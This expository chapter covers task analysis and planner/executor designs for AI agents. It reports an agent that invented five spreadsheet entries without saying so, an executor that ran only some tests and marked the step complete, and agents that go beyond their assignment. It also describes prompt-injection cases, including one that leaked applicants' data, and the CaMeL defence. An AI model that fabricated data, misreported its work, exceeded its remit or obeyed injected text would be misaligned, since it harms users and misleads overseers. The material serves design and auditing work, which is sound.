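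An analyst using HTA starts with goals and asks about actions later. Annett recommends stating a goal as a state of affairs, such as "the nail is flush with the wood", because people can reach the same goal in different ways. The basic unit is an operation, which is unrelated to the operational layer in J3016. An operation has a goal, an input that makes the goal active, an action, and feedback that shows when to stop. For the nail, the input is that it sticks out, the action is hammering, and the feedback is that it no longer sticks out.

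A plan states when each operation takes place. Annett describes three common types:

- A fixed sequence, as when a supermarket cashier finds out how a customer wants to pay only after pricing the goods.
- A rule that depends on circumstances. The cashier cleans the conveyor belt only if something has spilled.
- Operations that run at the same time. A warship's crew keeps scanning for submarines while it classifies the contacts it has already found.

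Annett sets out seven steps, the last two of which concern finding and testing remedies. For making a list, the earlier ones matter most, together with the loop in the *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart*, which comes from a handbook by Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Agree with the people involved on the goal, and on the evidence that would show someone has reached it.
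3. Gather information from several sources, such as manuals, experienced workers and accident records.
4. Split the goal into subgoals and write the plan. The subgoals must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole goal.
5. Decide for each subgoal whether to split it again, and repeat step 4 where the answer is yes.
6. Show the result to the people from step 2 and correct it.

### A vulnerable library

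Suppose a company runs a web service where customers book appointments. The service uses a library, which is a package of code that other programmers wrote. According to a public security advisory, attackers can exploit some versions of this library. A manager asks an agent to remove the vulnerable library by Friday without breaking the service.

The people involved may interpret the request differently. A security officer might want the library removed, while the manager would accept a version without the weakness. "Without breaking the service" could mean no interruption at all, or no lasting damage. Annett advises analysts to bring such differences into the open early and to ask what objective evidence would show success. Suppose everyone agrees that, by the end of Friday, no running copy of the service should contain a vulnerable version of the library, and customers should be able to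 do everything they could do before.

That goal splits into six subgoals:

- **A.** It is clear what has to change.
- **B.** There is a workable way to change it.
- **C.** The changed code passes its tests.
- **D.** The work still fits what is happening around it.
- **E.** The running service uses the changed code and works.
- **F.** The manager knows the outcome.

The plan is to reach A, B, C, E and F in that order. D runs alongside B, C and E, because a colleague can change the same code at any point before the release and the time left before Friday keeps shrinking.

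### When to stop splitting

An analyst could keep splitting tasks down to individual keystrokes. Annett and Duncan's rule, which they call the p × c criterion, is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptably small. This directs the analyst's effort to the parts of the job where mistakes are likely or serious.

The company might accept an expected loss of up to $100 from any one part of the job. Its analyst starts with subgoal E, the release, and estimates a 5% chance that the new version breaks the service. An outage costs $5,000 an hour, and without a separate check, people might take four hours to notice it. The expected loss is 0.05 × 4 × $5,000 = $1,000, ten times the limit, so the analyst has to split the release further.

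Splitting it produces four functions: getting approval, deploying the new version, checking the running service, and undoing the release if the check fails. Suppose the check and the reversal together take 12 minutes. A bad deployment then usually costs $1,000, and the expected loss from deploying falls to 0.05 × $1,000 = $50. If the check misses one broken release in twenty, there is also a 0.25% chance of the full four-hour outage, which adds another $50. Both figures are under the limit, so the analyst can stop.

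Reading the advisory doesn't need to be split into smaller steps. If there is a 2% chance of misreading it, and a later test would reveal the mistake at a cost of $400 in repeated work, the expected loss is $8. Even if the true probability were ten times higher, the expected loss would be only $80. That margin is useful because Annett concedes that analysts often have to estimate both numbers. The probability also depends on who or what does the work, so replacing the agent's language model is a reason to recheck the figures.

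The p × c criterion is not quite enough to define an agent's core task. Choosing a new version of the library and typing its number into a file may both be easy to get right, yet the choice could be made by someone who never edits the file. A list that will later help divide the work should therefore include them as separate entries. Annett's broader rule allows for this, because it continues the analysis until it contains all the information its purpose requires. For design work, Annett also suggests stopping before the description mentions particular equipment, so "Find every place where the service uses the library" is a better entry than the name of a search command.

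### The twenty functions

Analysing all six subgoals this way gives the following list. Functions 1–4 belong to subgoal A, 5–7 to B, 8–11 to C, 12–15 to D, 16–19 to E, and 20 to F.

1. Receive the request, including its deadline and its condition.
2. Settle what counts as finished.
3. Read the advisory to learn which versions are vulnerable.
4. Find every place where the service uses the library, including copies that other libraries bring in.
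5. Choose a version to move to.
6. Decide on the steps and their order.
7. Ask for access to any system that the work requires.
8. Edit the file that specifies the library's version.
9. Edit the code that relied on how the old version behaved.
10. Run the tests.
11. Find the cause of any test failure.
12. Notice a colleague's conflicting change.
13. Reconcile the two changes.
14. Keep track of the time left before Friday.
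15. Decide what gives way if the deadline and the condition conflict.
16. Get approval for the release.
17. Deploy the new version.
18. Check that the running service works and no longer contains a vulnerable version.
19. Undo the release if the service has broken.
20. Report the outcome, including anything unfinished.

The numbers are for reference and do not give the order of events. If a test fails, for example, function 11 leads back to 8 or 9. If a colleague's change conflicts with the work, function 13 leads back to 10. An easy run might never involve functions 11, 13, 15 or 19, but they are on the list because Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should happen.

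Function 12 shows why all four parts of an operation are worth writing out. Its goal is that nobody's work gets lost. The input is a change by someone else to the same files, the action is comparing the two versions, and the feedback is a clear answer about whether they conflict. The comparison will usually find no conflict and leave no visible result.

The list starts with the request, so it leaves out the earlier decisions to fix the vulnerability and to pick Friday. Those decisions would appear in an analysis of the company's security work as a whole. The list also doesn't specify who performs each function. The agent might do all twenty, or a person might do several.

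### Working upwards from records

Agents usually leave a record of every tool call, so an analyst can also start from what agents did and reconstruct the goals. This takes a lot of interpretation. According to *AgentTrails* (2026), the logs of tool-using agents are chronological and leave the dependencies between steps implicit. If an agent edits a file and then runs a test, the log shows the order but not whether the test was meant to check that edit.

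In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to recover the hierarchy. They collected 48 recordings of people and 64 of agents doing 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. Their software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose, so that widening columns, making a header bold and adding borders became a single step of formatting a spreadsheet. It named the goals of the small steps and derived the larger goals from them, up to the whole task. A model then checked whether each step's actions matched its stated goal. The actions matched in 95.6% of the agents' steps and 92.8% of the people's.

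One weakness of that check is that a hierarchy recovered from records can include a function that nobody performed. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent does something other than what the user asked, the recovered steps often just restate the user's instruction, because the agent rarely mentions the change. In one task, an agent that could not read some scanned receipts made up five entries and put them in a spreadsheet, but the recovered step still described a script for extracting data from the receipts.

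In March 2026, Wang and a partly different team used the same method on a much larger collection. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, containing 72,342 tasks in total. The team had a language model match a sample of more than 10,000 tasks to the occupations and work activities in a US government database. The tasks came overwhelmingly from computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of its work is digital.

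They then collected available records of agents attempting the benchmarks, recovered the workflows, and counted the smallest steps in each as a measure of the task's complexity. They preferred this to the time a person would take, which varies with skill, and to the number of actions, which varies with an agent's tools. As a check, they had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels of complexity, and its answers matched the ranking 82.6% of the time. Agents succeeded much less often as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, where they were strongest. In most fields outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps.

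This is useful for finding out where agents fail, but less useful for finding out what a job requires. An agent that never looked for a colleague's conflicting change would produce a shorter workflow, making the job seem simpler than it was. The 82.6% figure would not reveal the omission, because it concerns the ranking of tasks and not whether a workflow is complete. The benchmarks also contain very little interaction with other people, so the records would seldom include functions such as asking for access or getting approval.

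Rare functions are also easy to omit. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) describes a method that builds agents from the records of software projects, keeping only the activities that pass a threshold. These activities determine what the agent is responsible for. If a company had undone 3 of its last 200 releases, a threshold of 5% would remove function 19, although that function limits the damage from an outage. For the same reason, McKnight and Adams did not rely on watching drivers.

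It makes sense to draw up the list from the goal downwards and then compare it with records of the agent's work. If a recorded step doesn't fit anywhere on the list, the list is probably missing a function. A function that never appears in the records needs a closer look, because the agent may have neglected it or never needed it.

### When the agent does the analysis

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) build HTA into the agent itself, citing Stanton's guide in *Human Tool*. Their agent splits a task repeatedly until it reaches parts that someone can carry out, and at each point it decides whether to act or to call on a person. Thirty-two participants each used the agent to plan a trip or outline a story, and did a comparable task with an ordinary assistant that could not call on them in this way. Tang and colleagues report better results with their agent and, in the kind of task where AI is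 stronger, a lower perceived workload.

The experiment does not show whether HTA caused the improvement. The two systems differed only in whether the agent could call on the participant as a tool, but that feature combines the task analysis with rules for when to ask and how to phrase the request. The agent also split tasks until the parts were executable, without considering how serious a failure would be. That may be fine for a holiday itinerary, where a mistake is easy to correct, but in the library example it could leave the release as a single item.

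There is some indirect evidence that a person should write the hierarchy rather than a model. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026) gave language models hierarchical task networks, a related format from automated planning that specifies how to break large tasks into smaller ones. Networks written by hand greatly improved the models' performance, and networks written by a language model helped less. With this kind of guidance, a 20-billion-parameter model could outperform one with 120 billion. The evidence is indirect because they measured how well the models did the tasks. A company could reasonably let a model draft the list as long as people who know the job correct it.

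### How the analysis goes wrong

HTA is harder than it looks. In a study Annett describes, students analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea, and most did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy. More training helped but didn't solve all the problems. In a survey of 30 task analyses from the defence industry, only half specified a stopping rule. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, warns that large tasks take a lot of time and labour to analyse.

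A task also has no single correct hierarchy. *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) raises the question of why an analyst should split even a simple hammering task into two subgoals rather than three. Two competent analysts might divide the library job differently. This does little harm if the same functions appear at the bottom of both hierarchies, but some mistakes change which functions appear.

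An analyst who copies the human procedure will get the large steps mostly right but the small ones wrong. In the 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues, people and agents shared 83.0% of their large steps. One level down, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote programs for the task, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who did not. A copied list might include opening a ticket in a browser, which the agent has no need to do. It might also omit checks that people make without thinking. Someone who designs a slide by hand sees each change immediately, but an agent that generates the slide with a program has to open the result separately. The analyst can recognize this fault when some listed functions never occur in the agent's records and some recorded steps are missing from the list.

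Analysts tend to omit monitoring because it usually produces no output. In a list without monitoring, every function produces a file, a message or a test result, and the plan is one sequence with nothing running alongside it. The agent can complete every item and still overwrite a colleague's work. Annett blames a similar neglect of feedback partly on wording tasks as "do x", which leaves out whether x worked, instead of "achieve state x". Changing "deploy the new version" to "customers are using the new version without errors" makes the missing check obvious.

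Some software makes the check explicit. ChatHTN, a planner described in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), queries ChatGPT for a way to break up a task when it has no method for that task. It then adds a verifier task after the resulting steps, which can proceed only if the intended effects are in place. This would detect a failed deployment but not necessarily a change a colleague made halfway through, so function 12 needs its own entry.

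One tool call can contain a decision as well as an action, so an analysis that stops at tool calls can miss steps that fail separately. *Aegis* (2025), a study of agent failures, splits an airline agent's call for changing a reservation into judging whether the rules permit the change and making it, because either can fail without the other. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a prompt for a bug-fixing agent in which a subgoal counts as atomic once it amounts to a single tool call, which is practical for running the agent.

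In the library example, a single tool call can both choose a version and write it into the file. If the service is still vulnerable afterwards, a list of tool calls shows that the edit was wrong, but not whether the agent misread the advisory, chose badly or mistyped a digit. Conversely, finding every use of the library is a single task, but it may take thirty searches and fill thirty lines of the list. The list also changes whenever someone gives the agent a new tool, even though the job stays the same.

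## Sorting the functions into layers: planners and executors

The twenty functions in the library example are still one flat list. J3016 sorts driving functions into strategic, tactical and operational layers. Agent software often has its own layers, with a planner that decides the sequence of steps and an executor that carries them out. The two divisions match only in part, so a designer can't rely on the software's structure alone to assign each function to a J3016 layer. The split between planner and executor comes from robotics, where engineers had to work out what a planner should hand over to an executor and when it should take the work back.

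### STRIPS and PLANEX1

Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot called Shakey that could move between rooms, push boxes and take television pictures. A program called STRIPS wrote Shakey's plans, and another called PLANEX1 executed them. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how the two worked together.

STRIPS modeled the world as a set of logical statements about things like where each box stood and whether a door was open. For each action the robot could perform, STRIPS also had a description of what had to be true beforehand and what the action would change. A plan was a sequence of actions that should end with the task done.

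PLANEX1 received more than the sequence. STRIPS also passed down the statements that each action relied on and the ones it should make true. From these, PLANEX1 worked out the minimum that had to be true at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every action, it checked these sets of conditions, starting from the end of the plan:

1. If the final set held, the task was complete.
2. Otherwise, PLANEX1 found the latest point in the plan whose conditions held and ran the next action from there.
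3. If no set held, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

Fikes traces how this should work when the robot has to push three boxes together and its model is wrong. The model omits an obstacle, shows a closed door as open, and has the first box in the wrong place, when it is actually next to the second. The robot sets off for the first box, bumps into the obstacle and adds it to the model. The conditions for the same action still hold, so PLANEX1 repeats it by a different path. The robot then finds no box where it expected one and corrects the box's location in the model. PLANEX1 skips the step of pushing the first two boxes together because they already are. With the door closed, no set of conditions is satisfied, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room that rejoins the original plan just before its last step.

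In this design, the task never changes. The planner sends actions and their conditions to the executor, which returns corrected facts and requests a new plan when the old one no longer fits.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, describes how to store a plan so that STRIPS can reuse it as a single action in a later plan. A plan at one level can therefore be a single step at the level above.

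### Robots with three layers or seven

Planning took early robots a long time, and the world could change before they finished. A single unexpected result could also leave a robot carrying out its remaining steps in the wrong circumstances, while a researcher chased it to press the emergency stop. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recounts that at least three research groups independently arrived at similar solutions, with three components running at once:

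- A **controller** connects the sensors to the motors, for example to follow a wall, and keeps almost no memory.
- A **sequencer** chooses which of these behaviours to run and remembers what has happened so far.
- A **deliberator** performs slow computations that involve predictions, such as planning a path.

The controller may fail, but it must detect its own failures so that the sequencer and planner can respond. The planner is not always in charge. In one version it sends plans to the sequencer, but in Gat's own version the sequencer controls when the planner runs and may send it only a single query.

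The controller and the sequencer are close to J3016's operational and tactical layers, but the deliberator differs from J3016's strategic layer. Gat's robot Alfred competed in a contest to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. The deliberator worked out where Alfred was and planned its paths, but the organisers had chosen the errand. Gat puts path planning in the top layer because it takes a long time, whereas J3016 treats route choice as strategic because the decision is the user's.

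This difference is clearer in a larger hierarchy, the seven-level design for US Army research vehicles that Albus (2002) describes in *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. The lowest level plans 50 milliseconds ahead, and the levels above it plan half a second, 5 seconds, about a minute, 10 minutes, 2 hours and 24 hours ahead. Higher levels also replan less often. The lowest can replan every 5 milliseconds, and the level that plans about a minute ahead can replan every 5 seconds.

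At each level, a component receives a goal from above, breaks it into subgoals with priorities and deadlines, passes these down, and reports its status back up. Almost every component is therefore an executor to the one above it and a planner to the ones below. In Albus's military example, a human commander at the top sets the strategic goals and the rules of engagement, so even a component that plans 24 hours ahead may be working on someone else's goal. The upper levels existed largely on paper. Engineers had more or less fully built the planning for only the lowest three levels, which planned no more than 5 seconds ahead.

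### Single loops, separate planners and orchestrators

The agent that fixed the Swiss invoice error worked in a single loop. This design goes back to ReAct, a 2022 method named after "reason" and "act". The model writes a thought about the current situation before it chooses each action (*SemaClaw*, 2026). The same model plans and acts, so it can change its approach after any result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the drawbacks: the agent doesn't plan in advance, it can get stuck in a loop, and sending the whole history with every call is expensive.

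Plan-then-execute designs separate the two jobs:

1. A planner reads the request and writes a list of steps.
2. An executor, which may be a cheaper model, carries out the steps with tools.
3. If a step fails, the planner writes a new plan.

Independent steps can run at the same time, but an early failure can invalidate everything after it, and replanning takes time. The guide also describes a hybrid in which a planner sets the main steps and a ReAct loop carries out each one.

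An orchestrator is an agent that assigns parts of the work to other agents, each with its own tools. It calls another agent much as it would call a tool. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that the called agent treats the orchestrator as its user. In the library example, an orchestrator might give the code changes to one agent and the release to another, and neither would necessarily see the manager's original request.

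### Whether separation helps

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a web agent whose planner is separate from its executor. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor turns each step into clicks and typing. In a second version, the planner rewrites the plan after every action. Once the executor has opened the Contributors page, the new plan can include the contributor's name, which was not available at the start.

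The benchmark, WebArena-Lite, has 165 web tasks. An executor trained for such tasks completed 36.97% of them without a planner. Adding an untrained planner reduced this to 23.63%, because its plans did not suit the websites and confused the executor. With a planner trained on thousands of examples, the executor completed 43.63%. Replanning after every action raised this to 53.94%, and having both models also reason before answering raised it to 57.58%.

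Replanning therefore added more than the trained planner had added to the single loop. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating planning from execution, because the planner was trained on about 15,000 synthetic plans that the single loop wasn't trained on. *HiPER* (2026) also suggests that training matters. Asking a small untrained model to plan first reduced its success on simulated household tasks from 8.3% to 2.9%, while planning first generally helped models trained to do it.

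*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compares the designs more directly, using the same language model in each. One version works in a single loop. Another writes a plan and then works in the same loop with the plan as part of its text. In a third, an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals, and the software sends them to workers in the planned order. The results for one of the three models, DeepSeek-V4, were as follows:

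| Benchmark | Single loop | Loop with a written plan | Enforced hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 84.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 53.7% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

Writing a plan made little difference when nothing forced the agent to follow it. On three of the benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs kept to the declared plan, depending on the model and the benchmark. But enforcement explains only part of the hierarchy's better results. An executor that followed a fixed plan without revising it completed 55.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 84.0% for the hierarchy. How the plan divides the work and whether it can change seem to matter at least as much as whether the agent follows it.

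### A plan that outside text cannot rewrite

Separation can also protect an agent from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In a single loop, the model that reads a web page also chooses the next action, so a malicious sentence in a fake security advisory could make the library agent email the company's passwords to a stranger.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, fixes the plan before any such text arrives:

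1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that specifies the tool calls.
2. Other software runs the program and stores the results, which the privileged model never sees.
3. When a step involves understanding outside text, the program sends the text to a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that breaks a security rule.

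Hidden instructions can corrupt a summary or affect which branch of the program runs, but they cannot add a step that the program does not contain.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. But in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded in that test. CaMeL also completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks in *Kairos* (2026), and *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than lighter defences. All three papers present competing defences, and CaMeL may not have run at its best in their tests.

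Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to each agent in systems run by an orchestrator, and also found a substantial drawback. Across five models, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One of those two, GPT-5.5, had resisted every attack without CaMeL, although the researchers caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

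Much of the disadvantage comes from having to plan without seeing the data. If the advisory tells companies to replace their stored passwords after upgrading, a planner that cannot read it can include that step only by anticipating it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to anticipate such possibilities for agents that operate a computer through its screen. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked on it while following a legitimate branch of its plan.

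The protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The instruction did not change the orchestrator's plan, but the orchestrator included the summary in its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though every agent used CaMeL. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped all the attacks in the benchmark, but lowered scores on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

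### Is a planner tactical?

Erdogan and colleagues' planner looks tactical by J3016's division, although they describe its job as "strategic decision-making". The user had already decided to follow the top contributor, and the planner only had to work out how. One could argue that every planner is tactical, because its goal comes from someone else.

This is mostly right, but it depends on whose goal we mean. Every agent below an orchestrator gets its goal from above, and its instructions may look like a complete assignment. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes a car's mission as taking someone to a destination, and includes overtaking and parking among the goals under it. J3016 would classify both as tactical, although parking might look like the whole purpose of a component that only parks cars. We therefore have to define the layers relative to the assignment from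 the principal, the person or organisation the agent works for.

A better objection is that J3016 treats the route as strategic even when the destination is settled, and a planner that chooses between upgrading a library and replacing it seems to be choosing a route. But SAE excludes routes because the user decides them, and people who assign software work often leave the method open. If the security officer insists on replacing the library, the method becomes part of the assignment, and a planner that chose an upgrade instead would be making a strategic decision.

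A planner is tactical as long as it chooses among means its principal has left open. With an assignment such as "reduce customer complaints", it also has to decide what to achieve, which is strategic. It is harder to tell whether a subgoal the planner adopted along the way has become a new goal, and this needs a separate test.

### Why clock time is a poor guide

Time scale is a fairly good guide to a driving function's layer because traffic and physics determine how quickly each function must be done. Software work has no common pace. In the library example, the tests might run for 40 minutes, while the planner writes a complete plan in 20 seconds. A model might take three seconds to decide to miss the Friday deadline rather than risk an outage. Sorting by duration would make running the tests strategic and the decision to miss the deadline tactical. A faster computer could also move a function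 to another layer without changing the job.

Gat measured "fast" and "slow" against the rate at which the environment changes, so a fast enough planner could in principle be part of the controller. This comparison is useful for deciding how often an agent should check something, but it doesn't produce stable layers either, because the advisory may stay the same for weeks while colleagues edit the code every hour.

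The robot hierarchies suggest a better question: what does the function take as given?

- An operational function takes the step as given and determines only how to perform it.
- A tactical function takes the assignment as given and determines the steps.
- A strategic function determines the assignment.

This also fits driving. Steering takes the lane change as given, and deciding to change lanes takes the trip as given.

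### The library example in layers

Asking what each function takes as given sorts the twenty functions as follows:

| Layer | Functions |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 2 settle what counts as finished; 15 decide what gives way if the deadline and the condition conflict |
| Tactical | 1 receive the request; 5 choose a version; 6 decide on the steps; 7 ask for access; 11 find the cause of a test failure; 13 reconcile conflicting changes; 16 get approval; 20 report the outcome |
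| Tactical and operational | 12 notice a conflicting change; 14 keep track of the time; 18 check the running service; 19 undo the release |
| Operational | 3 read the advisory; 4 find every use of the library; 8 edit the version file; 9 edit the code; 10 run the tests; 17 deploy the new version |

Functions 2 and 15 are strategic even though both can come up in the middle of the work. If the service cannot be ready by Friday without an interruption, the manager's request does not determine whether meeting the deadline or avoiding the interruption matters more, so any answer adds to the assignment.

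In two of the tactical functions, 7 and 16, the agent makes a request and someone else answers it. The agent has to know that it needs access or approval and ask in time. Deciding whether and when to release is strategic, much like a driver's choice of when to leave. Permission to use a system is more like an operational design domain, because it limits where the agent can work.

Choosing a version is tactical only if any safe version would satisfy the people involved. If the newest version removed a feature that customers use, choosing it would mean deciding again what counts as finished.

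Each of the four functions in the third row spans the tactical and operational layers, as object and event detection and response does in J3016. For example, comparing two versions of a file is operational, but recognising that a colleague's edit makes the plan unworkable is tactical. Similarly, undoing a release involves deciding that it has failed as well as running the command.

The table doesn't show which component should perform each function. In a plan-then-execute design, the planner might write "move to a safe version" before anyone has read the advisory. The executor would then choose the version, which is a tactical decision. If the planner rewrites the plan after function 3, it can choose the version instead. In a single loop, one model performs functions from every layer that the designers haven't reserved for a person. The layers therefore have to describe functions, and a designer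 can't assume that everything an executor does is operational.

### How the division fails, and what the log shows

A good success rate can hide failures between planning and execution, so finding them requires reading the log. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), a loop guided by a plan had the highest final success on one benchmark, at 0.69, but it scored 0.48 on a measure of how reliable its steps were. A version that checked before executing scored 0.94 on that measure.

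A plan goes stale when the facts behind it change. Suppose the agent reads the advisory on Monday and plans to install version 4.2. On Wednesday, the publisher adds 4.2 to the list of vulnerable versions, and on Thursday the agent releases it. The log shows that the agent read the advisory only once, three days before the release. A reviewer can spot the stale plan much more easily if it records what each step relies on, as Shakey's plans did. If "4.2 is not vulnerable" is written beside the release step, the reviewer can look for the latest evidence for that claim.

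An executor may also redefine a step without reporting the change. The plan might include a step to run all the tests, but the tool call runs only the twelve in one folder, and the next entry marks the step as complete. To find this, a reviewer has to compare the wording of the step with the details of the call.

Skipped steps are easier to find, but it is harder to judge whether they were justified. PLANEX1 was designed to skip steps that the facts made unnecessary. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* counts a run as keeping its plan only if every step that could be checked appears in order, so a justified omission would count against the agent. Two people judging the same runs agreed only modestly about which had kept to the plan. A sensible rule is to accept an omission if an earlier log entry shows why the step was no longer needed.

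A handover can lose part of the goal. If an orchestrator tells another agent to "upgrade the library in the billing code", it has left out the Friday deadline and the condition that the service keep working. The second agent could do exactly as instructed and still cause an outage. Comparing the orchestrator's message with the manager's request reveals both omissions and additions, such as the planted instruction that reached the notification agent.

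A planner and an executor with the same goal may still work from different facts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had both components record their view of the situation while they solved puzzles and navigated simulated rooms. The two disagreed about the facts at least once in 85.0% of the failed runs, while the executor departed from its subgoal in only 31.1%. In one puzzle, the executor misread a box's position as one column too far to the right, pushed the box twice and made the puzzle impossible to solve.

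Disagreements also occurred in many runs where the executor followed every subgoal, so the 85.0% figure alone does not show that they caused the failures. Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which Li and colleagues gave one pair of models correct facts about the situation and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Such facts aren't available for most software tasks, but a designer can still have both components log their assumptions about the code and compare the entries.

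Li and colleagues also gave executors impossible subgoals. One model, GPT-5.6-sol, returned the work to the planner in only 0.4% of cases. When it was given the relevant facts, it did so in 94.5% of cases, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. In a software agent's log, a failure to return the work would probably appear as repeated attempts at one step, with similar errors and no new plan.

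## Telling planning apart from goal-setting

An agent forms many subgoals on the way to its goal. The library agent has to find every copy of the vulnerable library before it can replace any of them, so finding them is a step in its plan, even though the manager never asked for it. But if the agent notices that three other libraries are out of date and spends Thursday upgrading them, it is working on something nobody assigned. This problem can come up in almost any software job, whereas in driving it comes up only in marginal cases, such as a taxi choosing where to stop.

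### Desires, intentions and commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the classic account of intentions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People can have conflicting desires, but they can't sensibly intend to do two incompatible things. The woman in the overtaking example may want both to catch her train and to stay at home. Once she intends to catch it, she stops weighing the two unless something changes, and she has to solve new problems, such as which road to take. Her plan starts out incomplete, and she fills it in as she goes.

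Philosophers call deciding what to do "deliberation" and deciding how to do it "means-ends reasoning". We can't simply equate goal-setting with the first and planning with the second, because whatever answers a "how" question becomes a "what" one level down. Upgrading the library is how the agent removes the weakness, but it is also a task that the agent has to work out how to do.

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned beliefs, desires and intentions into a design for software, known as BDI. Pezzulo, Calvi and Castelfranchi call it the most famous agent architecture for this kind of reasoning. Rao and Georgeff also described three ways for an agent to commit to an intention:

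- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes that success is impossible.
- An open-minded agent also gives up if it no longer has the goal.

Suppose the manager cancels the upgrade on Wednesday because the company is closing the booking service. The upgrade is still possible and still unfinished, so only the open-minded agent stops.

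### Freedom over means and freedom over goals

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes executive autonomy, the freedom to choose means, from motivational autonomy, the freedom to choose goals. In a commentary in Duch, Tan and Franklin's *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), Castelfranchi contrasts a system that has its own internal motives with one that carries out orders but has some freedom about when and how. Autonomy is also always independence from a particular party in a particular matter. For example, the library agent might be free to choose a version without asking the manager, but not to release it.

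An agent that is free to choose its means is also free to form subgoals. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* distinguishes closed delegation, where the client specifies every action, from open delegation, where the client may specify only a result. A client who delegates openly also leaves the agent to find a plan, and sometimes to choose between alternatives. Clients often have to delegate this way because they lack the up-to-date local knowledge that the plan depends on. A manager who asks for the library to be gone by Friday has therefore agreed that the agent will form subgoals.

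Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe what it means to adopt someone else's goal: the contractor has the goal because the client has it, and only for as long as the client does. A contractor can still depart from the request in order to help:

- **Overhelp** goes beyond the request, as when the agent also upgrades the three other outdated libraries.
- **Critical help** achieves the requested result by a different method, as when someone asks for an upgrade and the agent removes the library altogether.
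- **Hyper-critical help** serves an interest that the client had not considered and leaves at least part of the request undone, as when the agent spends the week on a more serious weakness elsewhere.

All three could be useful, and Falcone and Castelfranchi think a real collaborator needs this kind of initiative. They also warn that it makes results less likely to match what the client expected. So an agent may go beyond its assignment even when it is trying to help.

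*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) summarises a stricter principle, proposed by Castelfranchi and colleagues, that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will serve other goals it already has. This is a sensible minimum, because an aim that the library agent cannot trace back to the manager's request isn't part of the plan. But too many aims would pass this test. The agent could reason that outdated libraries slow down the tests, that slow tests might delay the release, and that upgrading everything therefore helps to meet the Friday deadline.

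### Agents that revise their goals

A classical planning program such as STRIPS cannot change its goal. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) surveys agents that can change their goals and defines goal reasoning as the process by which agents continually reason about the goals they are pursuing.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, built an agent of this kind called ARTUE and tested it in a US Navy training simulation. In one scenario, a ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm arises. ARTUE responds in four steps:

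1. It detects a discrepancy between what it observes and what its plan predicted, such as signs of bad weather.
2. It looks for an explanation, in this case an approaching storm.
3. It forms a goal in response, such as taking shelter.
4. It manages its goals by deciding which to pursue now and what to do about the rest, including the cargo.

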